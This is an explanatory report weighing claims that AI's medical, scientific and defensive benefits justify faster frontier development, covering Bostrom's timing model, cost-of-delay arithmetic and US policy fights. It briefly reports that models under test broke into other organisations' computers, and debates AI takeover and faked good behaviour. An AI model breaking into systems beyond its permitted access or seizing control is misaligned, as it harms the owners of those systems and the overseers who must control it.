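# Medical, scientific and defensive uses of AI as arguments for faster frontier development

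## The argument and the policies it opposes

People who oppose regulating or slowing artificial intelligence (AI) often point to what it could do for medicine, science and defence. They say stronger AI will bring cures, discoveries and better protection against attack, so rules that hold back AI development will also hold back these benefits. Companies, investors, think tanks and officials have argued this way since at least 2023, most visibly in the United States. They have opposed policies ranging from state AI laws to a complete halt in training stronger models.

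On 3 September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced AI development" until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied the same day. "More capable AI systems could accelerate medical breakthroughs," said its president, Daniel Castro, adding that they could also advance research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He called AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative, and said China would carry on regardless of what the United States did.

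### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. AI will bring a large benefit, such as cures for diseases or better defence against cyberattacks.
2. The benefit depends on frontier models improving quickly. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually one of those trained with the most computing power.)
3. The proposed policy would slow that improvement.
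4. The loss from the delay outweighs the risk that the policy would avoid.
5. So lawmakers should reject the policy.

Castro covers nearly all of this in four paragraphs but supports some parts better than others. The only support for step 2 is the phrase "more capable". Castro gives no reason to think that the medical breakthroughs need stronger models than those already on sale. Benefits that are already tangible must come from existing systems, which a pause on new development would mostly not affect.

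Any of the steps can fail even if the others hold. The benefit may not arrive, or may be much smaller than promised. *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, an Axios news report from October 2023, describes critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both the great hopes and the great fears about AI as "AI hype". Or the benefit may be real and large but achievable with existing AI, in which case step 2 fails.

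Step 3 fails if the policy would not slow frontier development much. Castro wants safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside the development of stronger systems, which implies that at least some safety work is compatible with speed. His point about China is also in tension with his point about medicine. If Chinese developers continued during an American pause, the pause would delay new cures by less than it first appears, since a drug discovered with a Chinese model works just as well. Some delay would remain if American companies are ahead. But much of the loss to the United States would then be the loss of its lead, and a separate argument would be needed to show why that matters.

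People who agree about AI's benefits disagree sharply about the comparison in step 4. The cost-of-delay argument is that slowing AI causes deaths that earlier AI would have prevented. The investor Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder", Axios reported. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) quotes a September 2026 open letter in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI has the potential to "cure most major diseases". That same month, Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, so he evidently accepts step 1 but rejects the conclusion.

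In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She also thinks a society that stopped AI development would be unlikely to keep it stopped for a very long time. If she is right, stopping would delay the benefits of AI but rarely prevent them altogether.

Opponents of regulation can also question how much risk it would remove. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, answers that in the Anthropic and Meta cases the testers had given the models internet access by mistake. Londoño argues that better test environments would deal with that and a pause would add little, but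 concedes that the OpenAI case is a stronger example of lost control.

A reader can accept the first four steps without accepting the fifth. A legislature can amend a bill instead of rejecting it, for instance by exempting medical research. Some supporters also have reasons that don't depend on how many lives would be saved or lost. Sanders, for example, is objecting to who makes the decision when he says that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not settle the future of humanity.

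### Narrow AI, frontier models and wider use

Writers who make the argument often treat evidence that AI brings benefits as proof that those benefits require faster progress at the frontier. For example, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 10 August to ask for a pause. One of his reasons was that scientists had used AI to create new viruses, which he feared could lead to bioweapons. Londoño replied three days later that the viruses were good news because they attack drug-resistant bacteria. He also cited an AI tool that had found a treatment for a rare disease, and concluded: "Pausing AI development will stop these sorts of breakthroughs from happening."

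Neither breakthrough came from a general-purpose frontier model. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequences roughly as a chatbot's model learns from text. The team took versions with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small by frontier standards, and trained them further on some 15,000 genomes from one family of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They then prompted the models with the first few letters of a known virus's genome, filtered the results by computer and synthesised nearly 300 of the designs, of which sixteen worked. A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame *E. coli* bacteria that had become resistant to the known virus, while a mixture of similar natural viruses could not. This is good evidence for step 1,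 though it comes from the laboratory, not yet from patients.

Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025) describes a patient with idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease who was about to enter hospice care. An AI tool searched 4,000 existing medicines and ranked one first for the disease, and the patient went into remission after taking it.

Such tools are narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or reading mammograms. Evo is a borderline case because researchers had already used it to design several other kinds of genetic system, but it cannot write software or draft a contract. Whether a pause would have stopped this work depends on what the pause covers. Sanders wrote "Pause AI development" in his letter without qualification, and on the widest reading Londoño has a point. However, the letter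 went to three makers of general-purpose models, and the September bill refers to "advanced" AI. Sanders also conflated narrow and general-purpose AI when he cited a study of specialised genome models as a reason to halt the work of those three companies.

One defence of step 2 is that general progress in AI reaches medicine indirectly. *The Hidden Healthcare Cost of AI Overreach*, a Substack essay, cites the influence of AlphaGo, a game-playing system, on AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Genome models like Evo also use an approach taken from language models, which gives the defence some support. But AlphaGo was itself narrow AI, and researchers could still use existing methods during a pause. The example is a better argument for a broad, well-funded research field than for any particular speed of frontier development.

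Defensive applications, which use AI to protect against attack or disaster, support step 2 more directly. A defender looking for flaws in software competes with attackers looking for the same flaws, so it matters a good deal whose model is stronger. Londoño also makes this argument, and it does not depend on his medical examples.

Wider use of existing models is also separate from training stronger ones. A hospital can help more patients by adopting a model released last year, and a pause on training would not prevent that. The best-known pause proposal, an open letter from March 2023, called on laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months (quoted in a draft bill by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026). GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could have stayed in use. Supporters of frontier acceleration (developing more capable frontier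 models sooner through more investment, fewer rules or both) can reply that better models make adoption worthwhile. *The Hidden Healthcare Cost of AI Overreach* makes this argument, remarking that current AI is as bad as it will ever be.

### Four policies behind one word

"Regulation" in these disputes can mean at least four policies, and the five steps apply to each of them differently.

Some rules govern particular uses of AI. A state might require a doctor to review any insurance claim that an AI system proposes to refuse. Opponents of such a rule hardly need step 2, because a rule that keeps a useful medical tool out of hospitals harms patients directly, however fast frontier models improve. Much of the complaint in *The Hidden Healthcare Cost of AI Overreach* is of this kind, namely that compliance work slows research and that slow approval keeps older models on the market longer.

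Safety duties require the companies that train the strongest models to test them, submit to audits or guard against theft, but allow training to continue. Amodei proposes compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so at least one frontier company's chief executive thinks the burden is justified. When the argument is used against such duties, step 3 depends on how much time and money compliance takes. This could be close to nothing or considerable, and it will vary from bill to bill.

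The argument is used to support pre-emption, in which a federal law or policy overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Those who want faster development usually favour pre-emption because they think that differing state laws slow companies down. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that when Congress overrode the states in aviation, medical-device safety and other fields, it replaced their rules with federal ones. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have barred state rules with almost no federal ones to replace them. The benefits of uniform rules are an argument for a single national standard, but not for blocking state rules without replacing them.

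A pause is a deliberate halt to training more capable frontier models, for a fixed time or until conditions are met. The industry group American Innovators Network used the same word for the moratorium on state AI laws in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*, so a politician "for the pause" in 2025 might have wanted AI development to speed up. Some measures are milder than a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it, which a government could build without ever ordering a halt.

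The Sanders and Casar bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would delay benefits, while the ban would prevent any that only superintelligence could deliver. ITIF argues against "a sweeping ban on future advances", a phrase that does not distinguish between the pause and the ban.

How much would be lost under the ban also depends on the definition of superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar define it more broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some existing models might arguably qualify. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)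 reports that the company's president thought it might count as artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI at about the human level. If the ban covered models already in use, Castro's point about tangible benefits would be much stronger. The Trump administration has since made the term more confusing by adopting "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, a change that Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, dates to September 2026.

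### The disputes of 2023 to 2026

The open letter of March 2023 and Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 set out the opposing positions. In 2024 the main American contest was over SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for frontier developers. The dispute then moved to federal pre-emption, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate struck a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), Castro called the vote a major setback. Later that year the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined a call to prohibit superintelligence.

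By January 2026 Senator Ted Cruz was promoting the Sandbox Act, which Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, describes as part of a broader movement to remove constraints on AI. On 25 March the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, announced a bill against new AI data centres. In July Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described heavy election spending by AI super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. That month Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the workers had asked Washington to help build a way to slow AI. Sanders's letter followed in August and his bill in September. Days after the bill, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon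 Musk backed a slowdown, and President Trump rejected it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

All of these disputes involve the questions of whether the argument is sound and whether it works politically. Its soundness depends on how cures, discoveries and defences come about and on what each law would do to the pace of development. Its political success depends on visible benefits, which are the good results of AI that voters or lawmakers can see or have heard of, rather than those that someone has only promised. Evidence on one question settles little about the other. For example, the recovery of the patient with Castleman's disease is weak evidence that frontier models must improve faster, but it might still sway a voter who never asks what kind of AI was involved.

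## The case that delay costs lives

People who make this argument start from the number of people who die every day, and reason that each year of delay in AI development means more deaths that could have been prevented. Writers who accept this reasoning still disagree about how fast development should go, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and whose lives to count.

### From Andreessen to Barnett

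Marc Andreessen gave the bluntest version in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He wrote that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI could deal with many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concluded that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and called this "murder". He did not estimate the risk from AI to weigh against these benefits, and he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. A reader who thinks the risk is real could accept everything he wrote about medicine and still not know whether AI development should go faster.

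A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence makes a more careful argument. About 150,000 people die every day, the writer says, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in principle prevent nearly all of those deaths, but there are too few researchers to work on many useful problems. AI that could do the work of a human scientist might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, compared with the tens of thousands of top ones in the world now. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI, assuming that trials and laboratories can keep up, which is a separate dispute.

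Yet the same writer, who takes the death toll of delay seriously, wants AI development to slow down. The writer's grandparents are in their nineties, and fast progress may be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. The writer considers this a real drawback of slowing down but accepts it because the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery seems too high.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, also weighs both sides but favours faster development. Experts disagree about the effects of housing policy over twenty or thirty years, so he gives little weight to claims about the effects of AI policy over millions or billions of years. He focuses instead on people alive today, who stand to gain faster medical progress and much greater wealth. He also thinks the dangers and benefits have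 the same source, since an AI capable of wiping out humanity would have to be capable enough to cure ageing.

Barnett would accept a year's delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for a cut of one point. His support for acceleration therefore depends on two factual beliefs, that the probability of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. He defends the second by arguing that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. He also thinks current models behave well in the great majority of conversations and sees no evidence that this behaviour is faked.

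The historical argument is reasonable up to a point, but a plane crash leaves other people to investigate it, while the disputed risk from AI is an accident that would leave no one to do so. A commenter on Barnett's post, titotal, raised a different problem. Societies adapt more easily to a new technology when it arrives gradually, so learning from use is a reason to keep deploying AI but not obviously a reason to speed it up. Barnett wrote about models' good behaviour in January 2026, before that summer's disclosures of break-ins by models under test. Those incidents are evidence against the view that models reliably stay within limits, though a reckless break-in is different from the long-term deception he was dismissing.

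### How much risk is worth taking

A few weeks after Barnett, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in mathematical form. He was a more surprising source, since his earlier work did much to make human extinction a subject of academic study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die anyway.

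He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls arcane questions, such as whether digital minds have moral status. That leaves the question of whether people alive today would live longer on average if someone launched superintelligence.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live without advanced AI. Suppose also that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 per cent a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

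The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. At a constant death rate *m*, a person can expect to live 1/*m* more years, so 40 years corresponds to an *m*₀ of 1/40 and 1,400 years to an *m*₁ of 1/1,400. If the quality weights are equal, the right-hand side is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent.

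The 97 per cent threshold depends mostly on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good. A third is still a very high chance of killing everyone, but someone who expects AI to bring better cancer drugs and no cure for ageing cannot use the 97 per cent figure.

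The result is also about averages, which can hide how risky a gamble is. A launch with a 90 per cent chance of immediately killing everyone still gives a life expectancy of 140 years, more than three times the present figure. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would risk their lives on a coin toss to double their lifespan, and he builds that reluctance into his later models.

### How long to wait

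Developers could delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer, so they don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom therefore supposes that the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting reduces that risk, but some people die of ordinary causes before the launch.

Suppose the risk of dying in the launch is 50 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by about five percentage points. In the model, each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but half of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so the chance of missing a successful launch is only 1.25 per cent. Waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 20 per cent, another year cuts it by only two points, and the chance of missing a successful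 launch is also two per cent (2.5 per cent times 80 per cent). Launching becomes the better choice at about that level.

Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (about 0.105 for a tenth a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Rearranging the formula shows that the best moment comes when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever it was at the start. With safety progress of a tenth a year that is 19 per cent. With progress of a half a year it is about 3 per cent. When Bostrom says that the best delays are usually "modest", then, he does not mean that the launch at the end of them is safe.

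He then adds three complications. The first is a discount rate, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future. The second is a better quality of life after the launch, and the third is the idea that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. The figures in the table below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and all assume that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

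| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life afterwards twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And extra years worth less and less | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

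The results look stable here, but discounting matters far more when safety research is slow. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and research removes only 1 per cent of it a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With a 3 per cent discount rate, it is to wait 29 years. Discounting also lowers the go/no-go threshold. Adding 3 per cent to both death rates (with equal quality weights) reduces it from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are too far off to count for much.

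Bostrom finds that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting barely reduces the risk, and if it works very quickly, only a short wait is needed. The longest waits are justified when progress falls between these extremes. The case for delay therefore depends less on the size of today's risk than many advocates of a pause suppose, and more on whether they can show that researchers would use the time well.

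### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In his fuller model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then at 25 per cent for a year, and after that at 5 or 10 per cent. A month's pause after AGI is built would therefore reduce the risk much more than a month of slower progress beforehand.

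In one of Nick Bostrom's scenarios, AGI would arrive in five years, the risk today is 50 per cent and ordinary safety progress is 5 per cent a year. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If someone could bring AGI forward at will, the best plan would be to have it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, so the launch would come five years earlier. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date by much, and thinks that small changes to the length of the pause after arrival matter more.

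The model supports faster frontier development only if a real pause follows. Developers who raced to AGI and then released it immediately for fear of their rivals would skip the part of the plan that removes most of the risk. Bostrom says that the companies lead one another by a few months at most, which leaves a leading company little room to stop on its own. Someone would need to establish in advance a way to pause, which is close to what Joe Carlsmith calls "capability restraint".

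Bostrom's model supports safety testing. In one version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and developers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Testing raises the expected value of the outcome in every scenario Bostrom tries, provided that the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

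Bostrom is much less confident about pauses that governments might impose. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. Poorly designed rules could slow useful products without reducing the serious risks. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, with less openness and more interest in destructive uses. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, development might advance suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

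He presents these as possibilities without assigning probabilities, and he also mentions effects in the other direction, such as more money for safety research. Still, the list shows why a supporter of his model could favour a pause in principle but oppose a particular pause bill. He rates a voluntary pause by the leading developer above a government moratorium. He thinks an international ban could avoid some of the moratorium's faults but would be the most likely to become permanent.

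### A worked example

Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. The calculation that follows is this report's, not his. That rate is about 62 million deaths a year. If AI would have prevented all of them from the first day, a year's delay would result in 62 million deaths. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, an extinction risk of about 0.76 percentage points gives the same expected number of deaths. On this count, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

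A shorter delay or a less powerful AI lowers the price in proportion.

| Length of delay | AI would prevent every death | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 62 million lives, or 0.76 points of extinction risk | 6.2 million lives, or 0.076 points |
| One month | 5.2 million lives, or 0.063 points | 520,000 lives, or 0.0063 points |

Even the smallest of these figures is half a million people, so Andreessen is right that delay could lead to a very large number of deaths. But at that figure, a reduction in risk of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would justify a month's delay, and nobody can measure a change that small. In practice, people's answers will depend on whether they think a given delay reduces the risk at all.

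The same arithmetic applies to both of Barnett's examples. A year's delay that cuts the risk by ten points saves about thirteen times as many lives as it loses. A decade's delay would need to cut the risk by 7.6 points to save as many lives as it loses, but in his example it cuts the risk by only one point. Barnett estimates that nearly a billion people would die from disease and ageing during that decade. This is too high, since about 620 million people would die from all causes at current rates, but correcting it does not change his conclusion.

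Counting lives rather than years of life is fair if survivors would live for many centuries, because everyone who dies then loses about the same amount of time. If AI would add only a few years to the end of life, counting lives overstates the case for speed, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old and have few years left to lose, while extinction would also kill every child.

Bostrom's model also uses an unrealistic death rate. Its constant rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million that his own daily figure implies. The real rate is low now and will rise as today's population ages. This difference hardly affects the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends on average lifespans, but it matters a lot for short delays, because the model makes each of the next few years of waiting look three times as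 deadly as it would be. Putting the current rate of 0.76 per cent into his formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the first row of the earlier table to about eleven years. Accounting for the rise in death rates as people age would shorten that wait slightly, but on his other assumptions it would still be around a decade. His conclusion that delays should be short when the initial risk is moderate depends heavily on the constant death rate.

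### Future people

The most common objection to the person-affecting view is that it leaves out everyone who has yet to be born. Extinction would end eight billion lives and also prevent all later ones. Bostrom himself made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). In Barnett's summary, a future in which humanity spreads through space could hold more than 10²³ lives, so even a minute cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving billions of people through faster technology. On that view, the loss from delay calculated above is real but negligible.

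Barnett replies that an AI that destroyed humanity would probably build its own civilisation and could spread through space in our place, whereas an asteroid might leave the planet empty. He argues that the loss would therefore be a disaster for the people alive at the time, but not an astronomical one. David Denkenberger objected that this works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as good as one run by humans, since even a tiny difference becomes enormous at that scale. Barnett answered that humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover now would delay this only briefly by cosmic standards. Denkenberger responded that even a small chance of keeping control permanently would make the stakes huge again. Toby Tremlett added that people might use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before any AI can maintain its own power stations, in which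 case nothing would replace us.

Even a little concern for future generations can change Bostrom's result substantially, without relying on numbers like 10²³. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the basic model and assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, falling by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, still far more than anyone has now, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 per cent to about 6. The choice of 10 per cent is arbitrary, and the method simply finds the latest launch that keeps the loss of life expectancy within that limit.

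Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that people do care about future generations, since almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile and then lived out a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones, and often leave debts to future citizens. Both can be right if governments give future people a small weight, which in the basic model is enough to turn a delay of months into one of years.

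Accepting some risk can be consistent with concern for future generations. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, because waiting has its own dangers. He also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a worry if the people who decide when to launch are thinking mainly of themselves.

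### Medicine without superintelligence

Bostrom's surgery comparison assumes that the patient has no other treatment. He accepts that if ordinary research could slow ageing, people could wait much longer for a safe launch. For example, he says that if it became clear that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time, since most people alive today could still expect to live to see it.

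One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. He tries many rates of safety progress but treats medical progress as a side case, so his main results assume in effect that superintelligence is the only route to a much longer life. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal delay, but that progress has been slow so far. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

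That answer is hard to reconcile with the surgery comparison. If AI short of superintelligence can do much of the medical work, there is less reason to hurry towards the more dangerous kind. In reply to Barnett, Guy Raveh suggested developing scientific tools like AlphaFold quickly while slowing the large language models behind chatbots. Barnett doubts the two can be separated so easily. He points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI workers to do far more for health than specialised medical AI, and says they are dangerous for the same reason they are useful.

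### Harm and consent

Andreessen's word "murder" implies that people who delay a cure kill the patient. Barnett, more mildly, writes of policies that would impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today". Critics of this language say that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody blames a scientist who retires a year before making a discovery. On this account, slowing research withholds a benefit, which most people regard as less serious than causing an injury.

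Defenders of Barnett's position answer with the case of a gunman who stops a surgeon from saving a patient. The gunman harms the patient, even though he only prevents a benefit. A government that bans AI research by force looks more like him than like the retired scientist. The comparison is fair if the surgery is safe for everyone else. If it might also kill people in the next ward, stopping it may be right even though the patient dies. Societies already accept this kind of loss in drug trials, which take years while some patients die waiting for medicines that turn out to work.

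The distinction between causing harm and failing to provide a benefit does not help those who want to go faster. Launching a system that might kill everyone exposes people to a new danger, which is a harm by any definition. If harms matter more than lost benefits, that is a reason for more caution. If they matter equally, calling delay "murder" does not change how they should be weighed.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains mainly that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, which a surgeon would normally get from the patient. Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". He does not require unanimous consent, because that would amount to a ban. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange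 for living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise said that Bostrom's calculation leaves out what the patient wants, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient can decide for themselves and still want to know the odds. Analysing the trade-off does not settle who should make the choice, and he expects the actual decision process to be far from ideal. This is a sound defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't give a company permission to act on the results. A company that launched first would be imposing the risk without consent. A ban has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it stops a dying person who would gladly take the gamble from doing so.

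Bostrom expects people who are old, ill or poor to gain most from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If policy gives extra weight to those who are worse off, the best launch date moves earlier. He adds that what people say they want may differ from what would benefit them most, for instance because they care about their grandchildren. Some people with a great deal at stake favor caution. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post wrote that he had thought about the question while his wife was dying and still concluded that the risks were too great. The AI researcher Emma Pierson, who has a high genetic risk of breast cancer, also argued for slower progress in a 2026 essay. These examples are too few to show what most patients think, but they are a reason not to assume that most want faster development.

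### How far the paper can be quoted

Kulveit predicted that people would use the paper's surgery metaphor and motto to support acceleration, then retreat to its narrow calculation when challenged. Häggström calls the limits Bostrom sets on his analysis a "deniability clause" and dreads the paper reaching policymakers. In February, the economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the paper's abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The abstract mentions the "person-affecting stance" but doesn't explain that this leaves out future generations.

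Bostrom conceded that Kulveit's prediction was plausible and said that he has no talent for staying on message. He pointed out that the paper's title restricts it to existing people. He also said that he would argue for the person-affecting view only as one part of a more plausible mixture, and that he had left the analysis from the standpoint of extinction risk for another time. The paper disclaims support for any particular policy. Habryka was not satisfied, because Bostrom states some conclusions, including that surgery is "the appropriate analogy", without a reminder that they depend on the person-affecting view.

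The critics have a point about the wording, though they too sometimes quote extreme results. Häggström mentions that Bostrom's models can favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95 per cent. That is true of the basic model when safety research is making no progress, but with a 3 per cent discount rate the same case favours never launching.

A lobbyist could fairly cite the paper against a permanent ban, or against a long pause that begins well before anyone can build AGI. It would be a poor source for arguing against a law that requires developers to test their models before release, since testing always helps in Bostrom's scenarios.

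## The case that defence needs the strongest models first

A hospital that finds a flaw in its software a year after attackers did may already have lost its records, whereas a cure that arrives a year late still works. Supporters of faster development therefore make an argument about defence that doesn't depend on counting the deaths delay would cause. They say that dangerous capabilities are coming anyway and hostile people will eventually have them, so responsible developers or democratic countries must reach each capability first to give defenders time to prepare.

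People apply this argument to cybersecurity, to pandemics and biological attack, and to military competition with China. A head start helps more in some of these areas than in others, and the argument leads to quite different policies in each, though people often group them all under national security.

### Company submissions and the AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House asked companies and the public what a national AI plan should contain. OpenAI's reply, signed by its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), used competition with China as an argument against state laws. Lehane wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He wrote that states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that such laws could "undermine our national security". He proposed that companies work voluntarily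 with federal agencies, which would share classified intelligence on cyber, biological and other threats. In return, the companies would be protected from state rules on frontier model security, such as SB 1047.

Other submissions were similar. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, asked the government to regulate harmful uses and not the development of models. They warned that the country otherwise risked "surrendering America's leadership position". According to TechTarget, Google wanted federal rules to replace a "chaotic patchwork" of state ones.

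The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and tells agencies to consider withholding some AI funding from states with burdensome rules. It also says that because America leads, the risks in its frontier models are likely to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". This is an argument for being first, because a country that sees a danger early can prepare for it.

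On biology, the plan relies on regulation. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of "relying on voluntary attestation". In its submission, Anthropic (2025) reported that its latest model had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also found that R1, a free Chinese model, answered most of Anthropic's test questions on the subject even when the malicious intent was obvious. Anthropic concluded that the government should build up its ability to test models, and that developers should have to test theirs if evidence showed critical risks.

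None of these biological measures requires a stronger frontier model. A few months' warning also helps less in biology than in software, because a company can often fix a program in weeks and send the fix to every user, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Better models might help to design vaccines or spot outbreaks, but the submissions and the plan focus much more on controlling access to dangerous materials and knowledge.

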